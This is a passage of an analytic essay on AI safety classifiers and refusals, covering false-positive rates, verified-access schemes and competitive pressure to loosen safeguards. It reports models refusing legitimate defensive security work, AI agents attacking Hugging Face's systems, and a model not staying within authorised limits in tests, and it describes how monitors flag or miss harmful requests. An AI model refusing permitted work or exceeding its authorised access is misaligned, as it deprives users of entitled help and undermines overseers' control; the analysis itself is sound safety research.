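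The scores on Agents' Last Exam are harder to compare, because the 22.8% and the 17.6% come from different tasks, and the diverted ones might have been more difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a rough check. It scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did itself and 24.0% when the diverted tasks were included, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for it. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on the first set of tasks, seven points below Fable 5. Most of the drop on diverted tasks therefore probably came from the switch to a weaker model.

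The effect on the overall score is less certain. The newsletter says Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would give a combined score of 21.0%. But the reported combined score is 22.0%, which would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. If the switch lowered scores on diverted tasks by five points, it lowered the overall score by between 0.8 and 1.8 points.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes closest to a direct measurement of how blocking affects performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Opus models did the tasks on which Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened. Blocking seems to have lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about a twelfth of the unblocked score. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but it reports a standard error of around four points on a related test of scientific work, so part of the gap could be chance. Mythos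 5.1 also has some safeguards, so the comparison may miss part of the loss.

Blocking can also distort comparisons between models. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1%, Opus 5 scored 26.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, so some of Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 may come from fewer blocks rather than greater capability.

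### Why the number of blocks fell

Anthropic announced two large reductions in blocking over the summer. On 7 August, it reported that an updated classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1 and said its cybersecurity safeguards blocked "60% fewer false positives than before". Fewer false positives could come from better accuracy or looser rules, and both reductions seem to involve some of each.

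Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should flag. The company described harmless uses in detail, took advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

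Much of this improvement came from narrowing what the classifier was meant to block. At launch, the rule covered even a question about a blood test, just because it was about biology. A narrower rule is safe only if the classifier can apply it, and Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could help either a researcher or an attacker. The company checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It doesn't publish the miss rates before and after the change, which would show whether more dangerous requests now get through.

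The 85% figure also has two versions. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic later applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true only if those requests caused nearly all the biology-related fallbacks at launch. If so, the launch classifier mostly blocked requests from people who posed almost no risk.

The difference between accuracy and permission matters more for cybersecurity. On the same page, Anthropic says that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session, a count that includes correct blocks. It also says that Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Stopping a vulnerability search was a correct block under the old rules, so allowing it removes an intervention without correcting a classifier mistake.

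If 45 of every 100 interventions under the old safeguards were for vulnerability searches, permitting those searches would account for 45 of the 60 that disappeared, and better judgement for only 15. Anthropic doesn't give the real split. The baseline is the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which had become stricter in July, so some of the reduction may also only reverse that change. The July classifier targeted a technique for getting the model to identify vulnerabilities, and two months later Anthropic decided to let users do much the same thing openly.

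Fable 5.1 still passes penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs to Opus models. False positives remain more common in cybersecurity than elsewhere. Anthropic charges users for some requests blocked before the model has written anything, but only in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. It claims a rate below 0.1% for distillation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A user whose request is wrongly blocked in these areas can therefore be charged for it and also get a worse answer.

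### Narrow classifiers and cheap monitoring

The two generations of Constitutional Classifiers show how much a developer can gain by making a classifier more accurate while keeping its target narrow. Flagged traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and the classifiers also needed much less compute. The 2025 version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 2026 version used one-fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier that reads each question and answer together. That baseline isn't the 2025 system, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio.

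Those refusal rates aren't directly comparable with Fable 5's 5%, which is measured per session. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session with 20 requests would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag. The Constitutional Classifiers also covered a much narrower range of requests. Anthropic says it used to block only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons and is no longer certain this is enough for a more capable model. Even if a better classifier produces fewer false positives in each subject, the total can still rise because a more capable model is dangerous in more subjects.

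Anthropic also runs a check that flags suspicious conversations for later review instead of blocking them. The model assesses each conversation straight after answering, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On Fable 5, the check caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%.

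A wrong flag doesn't interrupt the user, so *g* is much smaller than for a block, although Anthropic may keep the conversation for investigation. But a flag also doesn't stop the answer from reaching the user. That may be acceptable for an attack that takes weeks of requests, because the developer can ban the account before the attacker finishes, but flagging doesn't help if the attacker needs only one answer.

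### Refusals of defensive security work

A model can also refuse because of its own training, without a separate classifier. In a study for the data company Scale, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) measured such refusals in 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. All the interactions came from legitimate defenders.

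| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All interactions | 12.2% |

System hardening had the highest refusal rate, though it is one of the most clearly protective tasks because it closes off weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Campbell attributes this to vocabulary. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", which people who only read logs seldom need. This is a correlation, and prompts with such words may also have asked for riskier things, but the gap between tasks is too large to dismiss.

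The model refused more often when told about the competition. Some prompts included statements such as "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for defenders. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the model treats a claim of permission as confirmation that the task is dangerous. Another possibility is that the model learned to distrust such claims because anyone can make them and attackers often do.

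The study doesn't show that the models refused too much overall. It contains no requests from attackers, so it can't measure how often the models fail to refuse them, and a 12.2% false-positive rate could be worth accepting if the refusals prevented enough serious attacks. Campbell also says that attackers face no equivalent constraints, but this is true only of attackers who don't use these models. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz gives the defenders' version of this complaint, which is that criminals can run openly available models with the guardrails removed. The more capable those models are, the less harm a refusal by a closed model prevents.

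### Verified access

A developer can reduce wrong blocks by checking who is asking. Suppose a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block. Under the cost rule, the developer should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. If a request carries a 1 in 1,000 chance when it comes from the general public but a 1 in 100,000 chance when it comes from verified security professionals, the developer should refuse the public and answer the professionals. Verification supplies context that the classifier can't get from the text. Campbell also recommends supplying such context.

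In February, OpenAI began a pilot of this kind, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The scheme is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the scheme gained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders, when many defenders were reporting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

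Daybreak has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply for it. Red also covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, and only organisations can apply. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these rules:

| Model | No verification | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
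| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI loosened its rules slightly during November. At first it offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red customers, then it extended them to Blue users inside organisations with Red approval. But overall, users must provide more proof for newer, more capable models, so a Blue user who moves to GPT-6.2 gets the same refusals as everyone else. This fits the cost rule, because a model that can do more damage raises *H* and so lowers the risk the developer should accept from each user.

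GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, gives an idea of what security defenders can miss when a model blocks their requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks, even among those Astra didn't refuse. The gap between the models therefore comes partly from extra training, and doesn't measure how much performance Astra loses to its safeguards.

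Anthropic has similar schemes. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work, and the company plans to add Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that allow professional biology work. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations.

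Identity checks can confirm who a user is without showing what they intend to do. Max Justicz, co-founder of a robotics company, told TechCrunch that he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence (Fernholz). OpenAI later tightened the requirements for individuals, who have needed a physical security key since 1 October. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over a verified account, but it doesn't stop a verified user who has bad intentions.

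A strict check also excludes people who would have done useful work. Justicz, who describes his interest in security as a hobby, pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug. Within two hours, it found a severe vulnerability that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. He also says, without giving measurements, that OpenAI has recently made Blue less useful for finding vulnerabilities. A hobbyist with Blue access who wanted to repeat the search with GPT-6.2 would now get standard safeguards and couldn't apply for Red as an individual.

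## Whether competition pushes developers to loosen or drop blockers

Every wrong block gives a customer a reason to try a rival's model, while the harm from a dangerous action the blocker misses may fall mostly on people who aren't customers. A developer that wants to keep its customers may therefore choose a looser blocker than would be best for everyone. This pressure depends on how much of the harm the developer pays for and how easily its customers can leave.

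### The developer's own threshold

In the cost rule, *H* counts harm to everyone. Suppose the developer pays for only a share *s* of it, through lawsuits, fines and lost sales. Its own interest is then to block an action only when

*p* > *g*/(*g* + *sH*).

If *g* is 1 and *H* is 100,000, a developer that bore all the harm would block once the risk reached about 1 in 100,000. If it bears 1% of the harm, that threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. If wrong blocks also drive customers away, so that the developer loses 5 instead of 1 on each, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200.

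At that setting, the blocker allows an action with a 1 in 10,000 risk, although the expected harm is ten times the loss from wrongly blocking it. A customer who bears none of the harm might still complain when the blocker stops an action with a 1 in 100 risk. Users can therefore find a blocker too strict even when it is far too loose for society.

A developer that bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe may choose a much less safe blocker. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a harm of 12 million times *g* justified a blocker that missed 0.1% of catastrophic actions and wrongly stopped 54% of acceptable ones. A developer that bore 1% of that harm would do best with a blocker that missed about 6% and wrongly stopped about 8%. Its customers would get a seventh as many wrong blocks, but sixty times as many catastrophes would occur.

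One reason for a small *s* is that a company can't pay out more than it has. If a catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage and the company can pay at most $10 billion, lawsuits alone can't raise *s* above 1%. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the very largest harms. Catastrophe blockers are meant to prevent those harms.

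But a developer also gets only part of the benefit of its model's useful work. If it receives 10% of the benefit and bears 10% of the harm, its threshold is the right one for society. It has an incentive to loosen the blocker only when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. When its share of the harm is larger, it may block more than it should, as when a company earns a few cents from a request but could lose a fortune in a scandal over the answer.

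### Alignment taxes

People who worry about this pressure often talk about an "alignment tax", meaning anything developers give up to make an AI system behave as they intend. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in how well the system does something customers want, a development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before release.

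A blocker's performance tax is the useful actions it wrongly blocks. Labelling examples and training the classifier add to the development tax, and waiting for the classifier to become accurate adds to the delay. A developer can reduce one tax by increasing another. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier instead of waiting for a more precise one.

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If a model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on 10% of tasks, the three extra answers make the tax 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra.) By this measure, Redwood's story filter had a tax of at least 100%, because the language model wrote two or more sentences for each one used. The measure doesn't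 work if a task depends on one command that the blocker always forbids, because extra computing won't make the blocker allow it.

Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through an API can switch easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and became more widely used. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

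A company with no rivals would still have some of the same incentives to loosen its blockers, because customers pay less for a worse product and each day of delay loses sales. So when a developer loosens a blocker, competition may have had little to do with it.

Alignment training can also improve performance. Customers generally preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to models without that training. In separate tests, human raters on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to an untreated GPT-3 model with 175 billion. But this comparison did not cover content restrictions, the part of alignment most like a blocker.

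Leike expects performance taxes to matter less for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems don't have to compete for customers. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that figure to only 11%. A company could therefore put a much stricter blocker on its own research agents than its customers would accept, as long as the research didn't fall too far behind.

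### A race with one winner

A more pessimistic argument treats AI development as a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

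A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards rivals. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams, all with safety level *S*, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *Se*, so the team gains ε*Se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

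*S* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
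| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in these examples, while less enmity makes it less likely. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know no one's capability. If they know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which means taking every precaution. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

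The model assumes a single race in which every precaution slows a team down, with no customers, courts or regulators. It poorly describes a company choosing a blocker for a coding agent, because the company can change the threshold next week and win back customers who leave. Askell and colleagues add that AI development may be a race that never ends, and that companies entering a market second often do better because they can learn from the first company and use its research.

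One prediction that seems relevant to blockers is that developers have more reason to stop annoying customers with wrong blocks as their models' lead over rivals shrinks.

### Why safety might survive competition

Drug companies also profit from getting to market quickly, yet they don't generally abandon safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies selling them. These forces raise *s* in the formula above. A company that expects to stay in business for a long time also has a reputation to protect, and many of its employees care about how its products affect people.

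But these forces seem weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a neural network is, and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers. A company can also move to another country to avoid strict rules.

How much customers insist on a good blocker probably depends on whom it protects. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer suffers and may cancel the contract, so the developer bears much of the harm. A company that wants to leave an agent running overnight needs some assurance that it won't wreck anything. A reliable blocker makes that possible, as in auto mode, so it can help sell the product.

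If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims won't be the developer's customers. Those customers notice only the refusals. Competition is therefore likely to weaken blockers that protect outsiders more than it weakens blockers that protect users.

Even a user who is at risk may choose badly, because catastrophes are rare and wrong blocks are common. Suppose one task in 100,000 would end in catastrophe without a blocker, and a company runs 1,000 tasks a month. The company would need the blocker about once every eight years, on average, but might get several wrong blocks every month. Buyers who want autonomy also want few interruptions, so they reward an accurate blocker more than a cautious one.

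Shared standards are the most direct response to the competitive pressure to loosen blockers. Suppose two developers with strict blockers each earn 10. A developer that loosens its blocker takes 3 from the other, but adds an expected loss of 2 for each of them, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. If only one loosens, it earns 11 and its rival earns 5. If both loosen, neither takes customers from the other, and the two expected losses leave each with 6. Each developer earns 1 more by loosening, whatever its rival does, so both loosen and earn 6 instead of the 10 they would earn if a shared standard kept both blockers strict.

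A fine of slightly more than 1 for loosening a blocker would be enough to keep both blockers strict, even though each loosening leaves the two developers worse off by 4 in total. The developers would welcome such a fine if it applied to both, and they would still compete on everything else.

Companies might cooperate even without a regulator. Askell and colleagues argue that this is more likely if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate and gains little by cheating. Trust is particularly hard to establish for blockers because a rival can't easily find out how many catastrophic requests a model lets through, even though it can count how many harmless ones the model refuses.

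### Customers looking elsewhere

Some direct evidence suggests that blocks drive customers away. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quoted Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. The article also reports that Anthropic's new models would intervene less often on biology and cybersecurity.

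This would fit with customers' complaints leading Anthropic to loosen its safeguards, but the evidence is weak. Perla is one founder describing his own users, his business benefits when people use several models, and interventions were only part of the reason. Anthropic had also told Axios in June that it was starting out cautious and working to improve, so it may have planned to reduce blocking regardless of what its rivals did.

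Security teams have a stronger reason to switch, because a refusal can delay their response to an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that this happened in July to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the commercial model the company normally used refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and the change delayed its response.

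Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, recommends that security teams track how often models refuse their requests and keep an alternative ready. He thinks the refusals used to be worth tolerating because the models were much better, but that freely available models have closed most of the gap. This fits the race model's prediction that developers find it harder to stay cautious as their lead shrinks. Bianco also concedes that guardrails may be welcome for keeping agents in check, so his complaint is mainly about filters that protect outsiders.

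If customers do move to a model without a blocker, the original developer's blocker no longer protects anyone from what those customers do. Protection is also lost when users of a coding agent turn off its permission checks, but in that case the developer doesn't lose the sale.

### Loosening, exempting and removing

A developer under competitive pressure can loosen its blocker for everyone, exempt only users it has vetted, or remove the blocker altogether. These choices have very different effects on safety.

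Suppose a request classifier misses 1% of catastrophic requests. If vetted users make only 0.1% of all catastrophic requests, exempting them raises the share that gets through to about 1.1%. Loosening the classifier for everyone might raise that share to 10%, and removing the classifier would raise it to 100%. If the vetting were weaker and exempt users made 5% of the catastrophic requests, about 6% would get through.

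Some of Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 between July and September loosened its blockers, and the company now allows searches for software vulnerabilities that it used to block. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, and OpenAI offers the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. These are exemptions, which can reduce the pressure to loosen blockers for everyone because the customers with the best reason to complain get what they need.

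Competition isn't the only reason blockers are removed. Bianco says OpenAI had stripped the guardrails from the model that attacked Hugging Face for a test. Developers have to do something like this to measure what a model can do, so the case isn't evidence of commercial pressure, but it does show that removing a blocker is dangerous even inside a laboratory. Users can also train the refusals out of a downloadable model, whatever the developer intended.

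### Uber's delayed brakes

The clearest case of a company weakening a blocker because of false alarms comes from self-driving cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car did in the last few seconds before the crash.

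The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

At that point the car delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, although the car didn't warn the operator. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

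When the second was over, the car still didn't brake hard. Uber had limited how sharply the software could brake, and had designed it not to brake even that hard if a collision was already unavoidable. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing only the one-second pause would have triggered the alert earlier but would not have made the car brake hard. Even if the car had braked as hard as its limits allowed once it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg at a speed in the low or mid-30s, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The software's failure to recognise her earlier therefore mattered more than the pause. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car began braking more than four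 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

Uber had also disabled a second blocker, the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking, whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

Uber worried about false alarms for safety as well as comfort, because needless hard braking can cause a crash. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of those 25 may have had nothing to do with unnecessary braking, but they show that the danger was real. Uber's mistake was relying on one human operator to make up for the weaker automatic braking. It had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, which allowed it to run more test cars.

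After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed the car to brake more abruptly and kept Volvo's systems on. It reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the pause may have been unnecessary, but the cars were now limited to 25 mph, down from 45 mph. Uber had also made the software better at tracking people, so the blocker may have become more accurate as well as stricter.

The NTSB's investigation did not show that competition caused any of this. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and named among the contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Press reports came closer to blaming commercial pressure. Streetsblog California (2018) cited a report that Uber was rushing to offer rides to paying passengers by the end of the year, and another in which two anonymous sources said the company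 had made the braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. That internal deadline might reflect competition with other self-driving companies or a desire to start earning money.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

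The cost rule partly supports the clause, since a miss adds less harm when a rival's model already offers criminals the same help. But every developer can reason this way. Once the least careful company lowers its standards, the next can lower its own to just above that level, and each step looks nearly harmless because the previous one has already happened.

The clause was still in the framework in September 2026, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI, although OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the document.

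Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely matches the race model, in which only a team with a clear lead can maintain full safety.

Both policies are evidence that the companies expect competition to limit how careful they can be, but neither shows that anyone changed a threshold because of a rival. They also cover far more than blockers, since they deal with when a company may train or release a model.

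### The pauses of 2026

The companies' actions later in the year point partly the other way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition for a slowdown. According to the petition, no laboratory could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But OpenAI had begun restricting its own training ten days earlier.

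After finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also stopped any work on its next model, Astra, that didn't meet new security requirements, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements.

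A pause of this kind works like an extremely over-cautious blocker, because it stops harmless research along with dangerous research. OpenAI accepted that loss, at least for a while, but it may have been smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's computing "moved rather than stopped" during the restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

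More pauses followed. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By the end of November, OpenAI was listing access rules for GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving the release seems to have delayed a product rather than ended the Astra line.

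Anthropic announced its next delay in November, without a particular incident prompting it. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive said the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Anthropic's February policy would not have required such a delay from a company without a significant lead, so a policy's wording does not reliably predict what a company will do.

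Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price proves little, since shares rise for many reasons, but this rise doesn't support the idea that investors punish every delay.

These pauses show that companies can give up weeks of progress for safety while rivals are close behind. They are weaker evidence about blockers in everyday use, because most of them followed embarrassing accidents, when regulators and the public were paying attention and *s* was unusually high. A company deciding whether to accept a few more misses in return for fewer complaints faces much less scrutiny, and outsiders may not notice the change.

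### Rules for everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI both now say that voluntary restraint isn't enough. Amodei wants mandatory testing by the government or independent auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. OpenAI proposes common standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the aim is partly to keep more careful companies from being disadvantaged, and that OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively.

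That claim comes from a company arguing for rules that would bind its rivals, and the company gives no figure for the cost. Critics suspect such rules would protect established companies from new ones. But a company that felt no competitive pressure would have less reason to ask for them, because it could take the precautions on its own.

Some legal requirements already exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's safety practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Laws like these can set a minimum safety standard for all competitors, which is how Askell and colleagues explain the drug industry's behaviour.

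OpenAI has also published figures on how its models' capabilities are growing, hoping to create a common measure of progress. In the race model, knowing everyone's capabilities often makes the race more dangerous, because a developer with a small lead cuts its precautions. Information about safety should help instead, because developers who could verify that their rivals' blockers were as strict as their own would have less reason to fear losing customers to a looser one.

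The most useful common rule for blockers would probably be a maximum miss rate, which independent testers would measure on the same catastrophic actions for every developer. A rule that required only "adequate safeguards" would let each developer choose its own threshold. With a fixed miss rate, a developer could reduce wrong blocks only by making its blocker more accurate, so competition for customers would reward better blockers instead of looser ones. To measure a very low miss rate, the testers would need a great many realistic catastrophic cases, and would have to keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them.
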